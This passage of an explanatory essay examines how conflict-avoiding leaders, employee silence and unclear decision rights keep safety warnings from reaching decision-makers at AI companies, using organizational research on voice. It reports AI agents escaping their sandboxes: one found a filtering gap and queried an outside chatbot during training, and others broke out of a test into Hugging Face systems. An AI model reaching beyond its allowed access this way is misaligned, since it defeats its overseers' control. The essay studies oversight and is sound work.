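# How conflict avoidance by leaders keeps safety concerns from decision-makers in AI companies

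## How a safety concern is supposed to travel inside an AI company

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, rely on their own staff to notice when a model does something dangerous. The staff who notice often can't stop the work themselves, so their warning has to pass through several other people to reach someone who can. One thing that can keep it from getting there is conflict avoidance by leaders, the habit of preventing, postponing or sidestepping open disagreement even when a decision depends on it.

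In an invented example, an engineer is watching a test of an unreleased model on a Thursday. The test is supposed to run offline, but the engineer sees in the log that the model has just fetched a page from a public website. The engineer cannot end the test, because it belongs to another team, and ending it would waste four days of computing and delay Monday's release review. So the engineer tells a team lead, who writes to the head of research, who asks the safety team for its view. The safety team takes the question to a group of senior colleagues, who advise the chief executive. Each person in this chain has some reason to wait for someone else to look first.

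Something similar happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 20 September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it within another three minutes. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

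That delay does not prove that anyone avoided an argument. A failed automatic stop is an engineering fault, and it can take hours to work out what an alert means or who has the access to end a job. Carrying out a stop has since become quick. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, though someone still has to make that decision.

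### Voice, silence and the right to decide

Much of the research on speaking up at work goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described voice as a way of "changing the objectionable state of affairs" (quoted in Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018, *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*). His other two categories were exit and loyalty, and Nechanska and colleagues point out that silence can belong to either. Some employees leave because nobody listens, while others stay, say nothing and hope that things improve, and may look content to their managers.

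The modern definition is narrower. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines "upward voice" as suggestions, concerns and information about problems that employees choose to communicate to someone in a higher position. A later review, Morrison (2022), excludes both talk among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders, so an engineer who mentions the log to a friend at the next desk or calls a newspaper has not used upward voice. Reporting involves choice even where company rules oblige staff to report incidents, because the rules leave the engineer to judge whether one line in a log amounts to an incident.

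Silence is the withholding of such a concern. It becomes organizational silence when it spreads through a workforce as a shared habit that newcomers pick up. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it. Voice can succeed where escalation fails, as when the engineer tells the team lead, who agrees but has no power over the test and tells no one else.

People keep quiet for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some fear retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion, exclusion or another penalty for raising a concern. Others believe that speaking up will change nothing, and a policy against retaliation does little for an employee who expects to be ignored rather than punished. Psychological safety, the shared belief in a group that its members can admit errors and disagree without being humiliated or punished, relates mainly to fear. The 2014 review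 *Employee Voice and Silence* treats it as one motive among many, and cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that it is more closely connected to warnings about problems, such as safety concerns, than to suggestions for improvement.

All of these terms describe people lower in the company, while conflict avoidance describes the person above them. It can exist even where psychological safety looks high. A chief executive may be warm, thank everyone who brings bad news, punish nobody, and still never settle a dispute between the head of research and the safety team. Staff in such a company have little to fear from raising concerns, but over time they learn that it is futile.

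Decision rights are rules about who may order, stop or restart an activity. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI promised to clarify decision rights for incidents of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The promise covered who may pause or terminate the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which implies that OpenAI's rules on at least some of these decisions had been unclear.

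### Who decides

Job titles vary, but the chain at a frontier company runs roughly as follows. Research leads train and test models, product leads prepare them for customers, and both are responsible for meeting a schedule. A safety team tests models for dangerous abilities and checks the safeguards. It sends its findings to an internal safety advisory group of senior staff from several departments, which recommends whether to proceed. The chief executive then decides, sometimes with a few other top managers. A safety committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and at some companies the board can reverse a decision.

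Companies publish parts of this arrangement in a safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how a concern enters the chain. Automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press may alert the company to a possible incident. Staff then assess whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate and, if necessary, contain it. An employee's worry therefore becomes an incident only once somebody else has classified it as one. In the invented case, a responder who files the web request under "network configuration" ends the matter without having to openly reject the employee's concern.

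How clear are these documents about who holds power? Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Protocols for go/no-go decisions came out best among the decision-making criteria, with ten of the twelve companies at 50% or more. The results were worse for the parts that a worried engineer would need:

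- On escalation procedures, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 10% or less.
- On functions that can push back against management, seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.
- On protection and channels for employees who speak up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90% and Microsoft and xAI 75%, while most of the others scored 10% or less.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases like "as appropriate" to hedge their commitments on major steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. In most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion.

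These grades measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The documents also change. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

When nobody in these chains decides, a release that needs a signature waits, but a test that is already running continues. A leader who puts off an argument about a release may therefore delay it, which is at least safe, while a leader who puts off an argument about a running test has in effect approved it. In August 2026 OpenAI reversed the default of continuing for alerts in its research environments. If a team cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects the team to pause the activity. The rule still needs people to apply it,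 or an automatic stop that works. The run of 20 September, a month later, continued after its alert for five times the 30-minute limit.

### Five points at which a concern can be lost

Back to the engineer and the web page. The warning can fail at five points.

1. Nobody voices it. The engineer reasons that the test will finish tonight anyway, and closes the log.
2. It gets softer on the way up. "The model got onto the internet" turns into "some unexpected network activity" in the team lead's message, and into "minor sandbox issue, under review" in the summary that reaches the chief executive.
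3. It goes into a file and no answer comes back. The engineer fills in the incident form and receives a ticket number.
4. The leader takes it in but makes no decision. The chief executive reads the full account, thanks the engineer, agrees that this is serious and suggests returning to it next week. The test is still running.
5. The leader hears it and overrules it. The chief executive tells the safety team that the risk looks small, that the test will continue, and that the responsibility lies with the chief executive alone.

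Conflict avoidance is easiest to see when a leader hears a concern but doesn't decide what to do about it. If the head of research wants to continue and the safety team wants to stop, the chief executive can avoid disappointing either by postponing the decision until next week. Conflict avoidance can also weaken or stop a concern before it reaches the leader. Managers who know that the boss dislikes confrontation will cut anything from a message that might provoke it. A reporting form can replace a conversation that nobody wants to have. An engineer whose last three warnings received friendly replies but no action may not send a fourth.

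Each of these losses can have causes other than conflict avoidance. An employee may stay silent out of fear, or because they believe the log line means nothing. A manager who squeezes ten issues into half a page will soften all of them. Reports go unanswered when three people have to read four hundred. A leader may leave a concern undecided because they have good grounds to wait for evidence, or because they don't know that the decision is theirs. It helps to ask the leader what evidence is missing, who will get it and by when, and what happens to the test in the meantime. A leader who is avoiding the argument usually can't answer the last question.

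A chief executive who tells the safety team directly that the test will continue has overruled its concern but has not avoided the conflict. That leader may be reckless, or badly wrong about the risk, but training them to welcome dissent would change little, because the dissent already got through. It might help to have an independent person or body that can stop work and does not answer to those responsible for the schedule. But if the chief executive decides privately to continue and lets the safety team find out from the release calendar, the leader has both overruled the concern and avoided the conflict.

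Most of these outcomes look the same to the engineer because the test continues and nobody explains why. Telling them apart requires evidence from higher up in the company.

### What evidence exists

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments and surveys in other workplaces. Morrison's second review drew on 158 papers published in leading journals between 2014 and 2021. *When Voice Matters*, a review of the effects of speaking up, counts more than 1,000 studies. It warns against the conventional view that speaking up is simply good for organizations, because the effects differ between individuals, groups and whole organizations, and between outcomes such as group harmony and job satisfaction. This research is good evidence of why people in general speak up or keep quiet, but it cannot show what happened in a particular company on a particular day.

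Official inquiries can reconstruct who told whom, and in what words, because investigators can demand memos and question witnesses, as they did after NASA lost two space shuttles. But governments tend to order inquiries after disasters, so the record over-represents reporting chains that failed. Warnings that got through, and arguments that ended in a cancelled launch, leave far fewer documents.

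There is less material on AI companies, and it is mostly journalism, court records, the companies' own reports and statements by people who left. Even basic facts, such as whether a safety team exists, can be in dispute. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. It is harder still for outsiders to establish what members of such a team told the chief executive.

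Company reports are more precise, but not about everything. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach gives the times of the agents' actions to the minute but identifies the people who judged those actions only as "on-call response staff" and "leaders". Former employees can describe the conversations that such reports leave out, though they often left because they lost an argument, and they saw only their own part of the chain. Court records contain testimony given under oath, which opposing lawyers can challenge. Even good testimony tends to show that a leader did not decide, but much less often shows why. A claim of conflict avoidance would be better supported by accounts from people with different interests that show the same leader repeatedly failing to decide unrelated questions.

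## Why employees who see a danger stay silent

A concern that nobody voices leaves no memo for investigators to find, so researchers who study silence mostly have to ask people afterwards what they held back and why.

### From a manager's fear to a shared belief

Much of this research goes back to Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, two professors at New York University who had noticed that people in their own organizations were not raising critical issues, as Knoll recounts in *Silence in Organizations* (2021). Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, tried to explain why most of a workforce keeps quiet, and not just why one person does. The argument, which Morrison and Milliken retell in *Sounds of Silence* for general readers, goes roughly like this:

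1. Top managers fear negative feedback. Most people do, and they ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack whoever brought it. Managers find criticism from subordinates less believable than criticism from above, and more threatening to their power.
2. Managers also hold beliefs that they seldom state. They think that employees look after themselves and can't be trusted, that the top of the company knows best, and that agreement is healthy while dissent is something to avoid.
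3. They run the company accordingly. They keep decisions to themselves and set up few channels for feedback from below. When they do ask for opinions, they ask people who are likely to agree with them. If someone objects to a plan, they assume that the person feels threatened by it or hasn't understood it.
4. Employees compare notes and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both.

Employees can wrongly conclude that speaking up is risky or pointless. If someone criticizes a project and then misses a promotion, colleagues may blame the criticism even if the reasons were unrelated. If managers ignore a few comments on one policy, staff may infer that they ignore all concerns. Managers may then mistake the resulting silence for agreement.

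The belief that dissent is unhealthy is similar to conflict avoidance. Morrison and Milliken describe a single climate of silence in which employees believe that speaking up is dangerous and that it is useless, even though these two beliefs need different remedies.

The theory has also been tested less than its influence suggests. According to Knoll, later researchers concentrated on individuals and teams, and the full sequence from a company's circumstances to its climate still has to be tested. Its predictions for AI companies are mixed, because Morrison and Milliken expected less silence in fast-moving industries, which need new ideas to survive, but more in companies with many layers of management.

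### Forty interviews

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in fields such as consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it was important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

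The interviewees could give several reasons for their silence. These are the fears and beliefs they mentioned, with the percentages converted back into people:

| Reason for silence | Share | People out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Being labelled a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% | 12 |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| Futility | 25% | 10 |
| Losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% | 9 |
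| Upsetting or harming someone else | 20% | 8 |

Each reason's count differs from the next by only one person, so the order means very little. No single reason dominates, and fewer than a quarter of the interviewees mentioned formal punishment. Many also pointed to their circumstances: 32.5% cited their own inexperience or low rank, 30% a hierarchical or unsupportive organization, and 20% a poor relationship with their supervisor.

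Several of these reasons have more to do with avoiding conflict than with fear of losing a job. A woman at an investment bank told the interviewers that power in her "consensus-oriented environment" came from being seen as "agreeable and easy to work with". That kind of pressure can work without anyone making a threat. Knoll describes a start-up that two researchers, Perlow and Repenning, followed from its founding to its closure. The founders had brought in managers to help with growth but could not reach agreement with them. People withheld their views to protect relationships that the firm depended on, and the firm failed.

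The interviews relied entirely on self-report and memory from a small and fairly young group. Milliken and colleagues suspect that any bias would understate silence, because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

### The decision as an inequality

Ethan Burris and Jim Detert, two researchers on voice, call the weighing of likely success and benefits against risks "voice calculus", as Greater Good Magazine's *How to Make It Safe for People to Speak Up at Work* (2023) reports. A simple version fits on one line:

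**speak if p × B > c**

Here p is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, B is the value of that change to the speaker, and c is the expected personal downside of speaking. It includes retaliation, weighted by how likely it is, plus time, awkwardness and strained relationships.

Some invented numbers can illustrate why the engineer who saw a supposedly offline model fetch a web page might stay silent. Stopping the test is worth 100 points to the engineer, and raising the concern has a downside of 10 points in time and awkwardness under any leader. A punishing leader adds 40 points of expected retaliation. An avoidant leader adds none, but cuts the chance that speaking up stops the test from 30% to 5%. The expected benefit then falls from 30 points to 5, which is less than the 10-point downside.

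| Leader | p | p × B | c | c with full protection from retaliation | Does the engineer speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 0.30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Punishing | 0.30 | 30 | 50 | 10 | Only with protection |
| Avoidant | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 10 | No, with or without protection |

Protection from retaliation solves the problem under the punishing leader because it lowers c back to 10. The avoidant leader doesn't retaliate, so the engineer will speak only if p rises above 0.10, which means the engineer must believe that more than one warning in ten has some effect.

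In practice, the same leader can affect both p and c. A boss who attacks the credibility of critics lowers p as well as raising c. An avoidant boss can also raise c, if colleagues blame the engineer for starting a quarrel that nobody will end. Because p is the engineer's own estimate, based partly on gossip, a leader who acts on warnings but never tells anyone may leave p about as low as a leader who does nothing.

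Employees may stay silent even about a large danger. In the example, an engineer who valued stopping the test at more than 200 would speak even to the avoidant leader, but B measures what the outcome is worth to the speaker, who usually gets only a small share of the benefit. Edmondson (2018) points out in *The Fearless Organization* that the gains from speaking up go to the organization or its customers, late and with low certainty, while silence protects the silent person immediately and almost surely. Early signs of danger also tend to be ambiguous. An engineer who sees a 2% chance that a strange log line means anything serious will discount B accordingly, so the inequality implies that companies lose their earliest and vaguest warnings first.

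Milliken and colleagues compared the decision to speak up or stay silent with an expected-utility calculation, but thought the comparison was incomplete. Frightened people more easily recall things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the risk of speaking up.

### Fear against futility

In surveys that ask about both motives, employees tend to cite futility more often than fear. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes an article that Burris co-wrote, with figures from the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey. In that survey, 26% of respondents had withheld information about problems or ideas for improvement because they thought speaking up was futile, and 20% because they feared personal consequences. In a large multinational corporation, employees withheld ideas from a direct supervisor 1.8 times as often because of futility as because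 of fear. Detert, Burris and Harrison give very similar figures, more than 25% and about 20%, but these may well come from the same Cornell survey and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the questions covered everyday problems and improvements, where the benefit of speaking up is typically small and "why bother?" is a natural reaction. Somebody who has seen a dangerous model behaviour may have different motives. Second, "it would have been pointless" is a more flattering answer to give a surveyor than "I was scared".

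Whether fear appears more common than futility also depends on how researchers group the answers. In the 2003 interviews, futility is about as common as each of the separate fears of being labeled, damaging relationships and losing a promotion, but much less common than all three combined.

Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless contributes to silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. Their evidence came from a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, and it does not depend on people's explanations of their own silence. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much smaller among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input. This is evidence that leaders matter, but it doesn't show whether employees stay silent because they expect to be ignored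 or because they expect to be an easy target, since a powerless person may expect both.

The best attempt to separate the causes of speaking up from the causes of holding back is by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, in a 2021 study that Morrison discusses in her later review of the field. They combined a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, with a six-month panel study that questioned the same people repeatedly. How much people spoke up depended most on whether they thought it would have an impact, while how much they deliberately held back depended most on psychological safety. Speaking up and holding back were not simply opposites, and the same employee can do a lot of both.

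This doesn't fit well with the inequality, which treats p and c as two sides of one decision. It is also in some tension with the surveys, in which people who had withheld something cited futility more often than fear. But it supports the practical point about avoidant leaders. If a company only makes its staff feel safe, they may hide less without many more of them coming forward.

### Bad news, and other people who know it

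People dislike delivering bad news even when they have nothing to fear from the recipient. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In the experiments that gave the effect its name, which Rosen and Tesser published in 1970, participants had to pass a message to another participant, a stranger with no power over them. They did so more readily and fully when the news was good. The experimenters observed this behavior directly instead of relying on self-report, but passing a message to a stranger is very different from telling a chief executive to halt a training run.

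Hierarchy appears to make employees more reluctant to speak up. Milliken and colleagues cite several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when they reported to superiors. This filtering seemed strongest among people who wanted promotion and did not trust their supervisor, although Milliken and colleagues call the evidence inconsistent. Morrison's review adds that employees who point out problems become more anxious, whereas those who offer suggestions feel proud. So an employee who raises a safety warning still bears some personal burden, even under a kind and attentive boss.

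A different obstacle arises when several people know about the same problem. Hussain and colleagues (2019) called it the voice bystander effect, after the finding that witnesses to an emergency are less likely to help when others are present. Using a workplace study and experiments, they argued that when more employees know about a problem, each feels less responsible for raising it and is less likely to tell a manager.

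The inequality gives a second reason for this, apart from responsibility. Suppose that five engineers see the log line, under the responsive leader with p = 0.30, and that each thinks every one of the other four has an even chance of reporting it. The chance that all four stay quiet is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Only then does a fifth report make a difference, so p shrinks to 0.30 × 0.06, which is about 0.02. Now p × B is 2 and c is still 10. All five keep quiet, each of them having expected someone else to talk. (This assumes that one report works as well as five. If a leader takes notice only when several people complain, knowing that colleagues are worried could raise p instead.)

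In the 2003 interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet believed that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. The bystander effect would produce that pattern, but so would a shared belief that the boss doesn't listen, and there is no way to tell from the interviews which explanation is right.

### Rules that employees rarely question

Edmondson describes a manufacturing technician who had an idea for speeding up production and kept it to himself. When interviewers asked why, he said, "I have kids in college." When they pressed him for an example of someone who had lost a job by speaking up, he answered that "everyone knows we never fire anybody".

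The technician was one of more than 230 employees of a multinational high-tech company, from all levels and regions, whom Detert and Edmondson interviewed about times when they did and did not speak up. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argue that people like him are not calculating at all. They follow rules about speaking to authority that they took on long ago and seldom examine. The interviews pointed to five:

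- Don't criticize what the boss may have helped to create.
- Don't speak without solid data.
- Don't speak up in front of the boss's boss.
- Don't say anything negative about the work in a group, because the boss may lose face.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

The rule about data is a particular problem for safety work, because an employee who waits for proof that a model is dangerous may not get it until the model causes an accident.

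Detert and Edmondson then tested whether the rules held outside that one company. Managers from many other companies read a fictional story about an employee with an important correction for the boss. They were significantly more likely to say they would raise the correction if the boss's boss was absent. In two further studies, Detert and Edmondson built questionnaires for the five rules. The answers helped predict silence even after the researchers accounted for other known causes. The story test shows what managers think they would do, and the questionnaire studies again rely on self-report.

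Even an excellent chief executive can do little about these rules if people bring them from home and school, and the evidence on whether the workplace shapes them is mixed. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, studied four organizations and found that members of the same team were no more alike in their rules than anyone else, which suggested that the workplace had little effect. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, studied 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organizations and found that teams and whole organizations did share rules. The rules also accounted for part of the link between how open team managers seemed and employees' motives for silence. The larger sample makes this the better evidence, but Knoll and colleagues could not follow how the rules developed over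 time, so they could not show that managers had caused the differences.

Glassenberg also found that conflict aversion made people withhold more, at least partly through the unspoken rules. Employees' own conflict avoidance can therefore keep a company from hearing a warning. An engineer who hates arguments may stay silent even when the boss would have welcomed the warning. An investigator who finds a silent team should not assume that its leader caused the silence.

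### What Morrison's later review changes

When Morrison reviewed the field for the second time, in 2022, the basic findings about safety and impact looked solid, but much of the advice based on them did not. She found the research on how leaders encourage employees to speak up so fragmented that it was "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders".

The largest gap she identifies is that the standard questionnaires cover suggestions and problems that matter to the organization's performance, but not misconduct, harassment or fraud. As a result, there is little research on employees who know that their company is doing something wrong. Some AI safety concerns are ordinary engineering problems, and the research is a fair guide to those. It is a weaker guide to concerns that the company is breaking its own safety framework.

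The evidence on formal channels is mixed. Employees with more access to tools such as suggestion boxes said they used them to share helpful ideas, but they also became more likely to hold back anything that might disturb group harmony. A new reporting form may therefore bring in more suggestions but not the uncomfortable warnings. Supervisors also give high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status colleagues do it more often. This lowers p for the junior staff who may be watching the logs.

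Employees speak up more as their relationship with a leader improves, but less once it becomes very close. An engineer who is friends with the head of research may have no fear of punishment and good reason to expect a hearing. The engineer may still not want to spoil an evening together by arguing about work.

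## What leaders who avoid conflict do with disagreement

Suppose the engineer does speak up and the warning reaches the chief executive intact. The head of safety wants to stop all tests until someone repairs the network filter that let the model reach a public website. The head of research says the repair will take a week, and that reaching one web page doesn't justify the delay. The chief executive likes both of them and hates confrontation.

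### Six ways around an argument

Leaders can avoid conflict most easily by agreeing with each side in private. The chief executive tells the head of safety that tests can't go on like this, and an hour later tells the head of research that the company can't stop everything over one web page. Both leave thinking the chief executive has sided with them. The head of safety might have taken a refusal to the board over the weekend, but has no reason to after what sounded like agreement. On Monday the tests are still running, and the safety team assumes that research has defied an order, although nobody gave one.

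Postponing a decision is almost as easy. It lets a test already under way continue, and whoever raised the concern has to spend more time and face more awkwardness with each new attempt. The engineer who expected 30 points of benefit from warning a responsive leader also expected to lose 10 points in time and awkwardness. If getting a decision takes three meetings, that loss grows to 30 points and cancels the benefit.

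Whoever sets the agenda for the leadership meeting can also leave out the filter, or list it as "infrastructure update" between hiring and office leases. Staff notice which subjects come up, even if nobody has refused to discuss anything. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Trevino, 2010), which drew on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, found that leaders further up the hierarchy, as well as immediate bosses, shaped whether people thought speaking up was safe and worthwhile. At worst, a company develops what MacMillan and colleagues (2020) call "opaque zones", where employees are unlikely to warn leaders about threats and leaders won't pay attention if they do.

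If the subject comes up anyway, the chief executive can "take it offline" and settle it privately with the head of research, without the engineer who knows what the log shows. Nobody else hears the reasons, so nobody can point out that one of them is wrong. Staff may copy the habit. The Systems Thinker, a management magazine, describes workplaces where people discuss a problem in hallways and break rooms, say nothing in the meeting, and rarely let the people they are discussing find out. Private talks before a meeting can be useful, but they cause problems when the decision never comes back to the group.

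The chief executive might instead ask a deputy to "get those two aligned". The deputy can't give orders to either of them, so the result is a statement both can accept, perhaps that tests will continue "with enhanced attention to network activity". The chief executive can then truthfully say that someone is handling the problem, and sends anyone who tries to raise it back to the deputy. If the chief executive had also given the deputy authority to stop the tests, this would have been ordinary delegation, and possibly the best decision available.

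The slowest response is to let the dissenter's role shrink. The head of safety keeps the title but is no longer invited to the planning meeting, then loses two engineers to another team, then discovers that a new "model readiness" group is doing half the job. Nobody ever says that the head of safety was wrong about the filter. Excluding someone for raising a concern is retaliation, even if the leader sees it as sparing everyone some unpleasantness. Colleagues who watch this happen will expect the same treatment if they object, so an avoidant leader can make people afraid to speak up as well as convinced that it is futile. Rules against retaliation are hard to apply here because there is no dismissal letter to contest, and reorganizations shrink people's jobs for many innocent reasons.

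### Skilled incompetence

In *Skilled Incompetence* (1986), Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor who studied why organizations fail to learn, described top executives who take pride in avoiding conflict because they believe it is best not to upset people. He called this behavior skilled because they do it without thinking, the way one rides a bicycle, and incompetent because it has results that nobody intended. Managers who don't share important facts or their suspicions about each other make bad decisions.

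Argyris called the habits themselves defensive routines. People use them "to prevent surprise, embarrassment, or threat", as Argyris put it in *Beware of Skilled Incompetence*, and they also prevent anyone from finding out what caused the threat. A mixed message is his standard example. It works in four steps, here with invented details:

1. A leader says something that contradicts itself: "Raise anything that worries you, and let's protect Monday's date."
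2. The leader carries on as if there were no contradiction.
3. The contradiction becomes undiscussable. An engineer who asked which half of the message counts would be accusing the leader of not meaning the other half.
4. The fact that it is undiscussable becomes undiscussable too. If the leader asks whether there is anything the team can't talk about, the team says no.

Because of the last step, a leader can't break the routine just by asking for honesty. The leader asks sincerely, hears that all is well, and believes it. The Systems Thinker's *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning* adds that each person involved feels the routine is imposed by the situation and by everyone else, although only the people involved can change it. The chief executive thinks bluntness would hurt the staff, the staff think the chief executive couldn't take it, and each side's tact confirms the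 other's belief.

Argyris distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct an error without questioning the rules and habits that produced it, from double-loop learning, in which they question those too. Repairing the network filter is single-loop learning, while asking why four people knew the filter was weak and none of them mentioned it in a meeting is double-loop learning. In 1994 Argyris argued that employee surveys, focus groups and managers' informal chats with staff mostly collect information for single-loop learning, and that they encourage employees to think their job is to criticize management, without having to examine their own part in the problem.

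Argyris's account of how silence sustains itself is persuasive, and many people will recognize what it describes, but it is hard to test. If he is right, a team that has undiscussable topics will say it has none, which is also what a team without any would say. He doesn't estimate how many companies have this problem.

### The silent killers

Michael Beer of Harvard Business School and Russell Eisenstat, then at the consultancy McKinsey, list six barriers that stop companies from carrying out their plans. The first barrier in their 2000 paper, *The Silent Killers of Strategy Implementation and Learning*, is "a top-down or laissez-faire senior management style". The others include unclear strategy with conflicting priorities, an ineffective senior team and poor vertical communication. Beer and Eisenstat argue that a company can't fix any of the others until it has fixed the first.

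A boss who dictates and one who stays out of things can have much the same effect on people lower down. Neither will argue a question through with someone who disagrees, because the first has already decided and the second doesn't intend to. *High Commitment Organizations* (Beer, 2025) has a diagram in which an "overly directive or disengaged" leader goes together with an ineffective top team and, further down the organization, with muddled priorities and poor communication between levels. If the top team never settles whether the safety filter or the release date matters more, each department will choose its own answer.

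In *The Silent Killers: Undiscussible Barriers to Organizational Fitness*, Beer reports on a dozen underperforming organizations where he and Eisenstat had run a structured feedback process. Top teams and the key managers below them had very similar views of what was wrong. But the lower levels had not told the top teams, who did nothing about the problems until the process made it possible to talk. A better reporting form would have told these leaders little they didn't already know.

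Beer and Eisenstat chose organizations that were doing badly, so their cases can't show whether successful ones are any more candid. Beer also developed and promotes the feedback process that revealed the barriers. He is blunter about the leader in his more recent *Why and how systemic change overcomes ineffectiveness* (Open Access Government, 2024), where he writes that how far a company faces up to its problems depends partly on whether the person at the top can do so. He lists this alongside a failure to delegate authority and decision rights.

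### What surveys of passive leaders found

Most of the numbers come from research on passive or laissez-faire leadership. Researchers usually ask employees how often their boss is absent when needed, avoids making decisions or is slow to answer urgent questions. Buch and colleagues (2015) stress that this is more than a lack of leadership, because the boss fails to meet subordinates' legitimate expectations.

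In a 2007 survey of 2,273 Norwegian employees by Anders Skogstad and colleagues, those with laissez-faire bosses reported more role ambiguity (not knowing what others expect of them), more role conflict (receiving incompatible demands), more quarrels with coworkers and more bullying. One would expect role conflict under a chief executive who has promised tests to one department and a pause to another. But employees answered all the questions at the same time, so those who were miserable at work may have given their boss poor marks for everything.

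A later Norwegian study, *The moderating effect of laissez-faire leadership* (Ågotnes and colleagues, 2018), dealt with part of that problem by following people over two years. Earlier conflicts with coworkers predicted new cases of bullying, and did so more strongly where the superior was passive. This is direct evidence against expecting quarrels to die down if the boss stays out of them, at least for the minority that turn nasty.

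In *Divergent Effects of Transformational and Passive Leadership on Employee Safety*, Kelloway, Mullen and Francis (2006) compared leaders who were passive about safety with transformational leaders, who inspired people to work safely and set an example. They found that passivity was a separate trait, and that measuring it improved predictions even after they accounted for transformational leadership. Passivity went with a poorer safety climate and less awareness of hazards, which in turn predicted accidents and injuries. A leader who speaks well about safety but then ignores questions may lose much of what the speech achieved. Active mistreatment also does harm: in *Destructive forms of leadership*, Mullen, Fiset and Rhéaume (2018) found that abusive supervision had a standardized effect of −0.41 on safety climate, where 0 means no relationship.

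For *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts in a restaurant chain about their general manager, then followed 223 shift managers over ten months. Openness, meaning that the manager visibly welcomed input, was the behavior most consistently linked to speaking up. The effects were modest. Leadership accounted for an additional 6% of the differences in speaking up among the crew, and for 2% among the shift managers after adjusting for how much each had spoken up before. Detert and Burris thought the effect might be larger in other industries, because restaurant workers can easily take their skills to "the store down the street". That isn't an obvious reason to expect a larger effect among AI researchers, who can also move to other employers.

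*Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), by Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel, reports a field study in which managers who doubted their own competence asked for less input, and their employees offered less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers led some participants to feel inadequate in a manager's role. These participants asked for fewer opinions, thought less of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to act on the suggestion. Because the researchers induced the doubt, the experiment is better evidence than a survey that self-doubt causes managers to discourage input. The findings also suggest that a chief executive who cuts short a technical argument may be afraid of not being able to follow it, rather than averse to conflict.

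Passive leadership is a poor proxy for conflict avoidance, although both can involve postponing disputes and leaving nobody in charge of them. A boss can be passive because of overwork, indifference or a second job, without fearing argument. And many leaders who avoid conflict are not passive. A chief executive who answers every message within minutes, decides on products and budgets without hesitation, and goes vague only when two deputies disagree would score very low on a questionnaire measuring laissez-faire leadership. So would one who energetically reassures both sides.

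Most of this research also concerns immediate supervisors in ordinary workplaces, not chief executives. It is fair evidence that leaders harm their subordinates when they avoid making decisions. It provides little evidence about private assurances or shrinking roles, which a researcher could measure only by asking what a leader does when people disagree.

### The case for leaving arguments alone

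Many managers avoid conflict because they have seen it harm teams, and a good deal of research supports their concern. Researchers distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the content of the work (such as whether the web request was dangerous), from relationship conflict, which is about personalities, values and personal friction (such as whether the head of safety is a pompous alarmist). Later researchers added process conflict, over who does what and how, and status conflict, over rank within the team.

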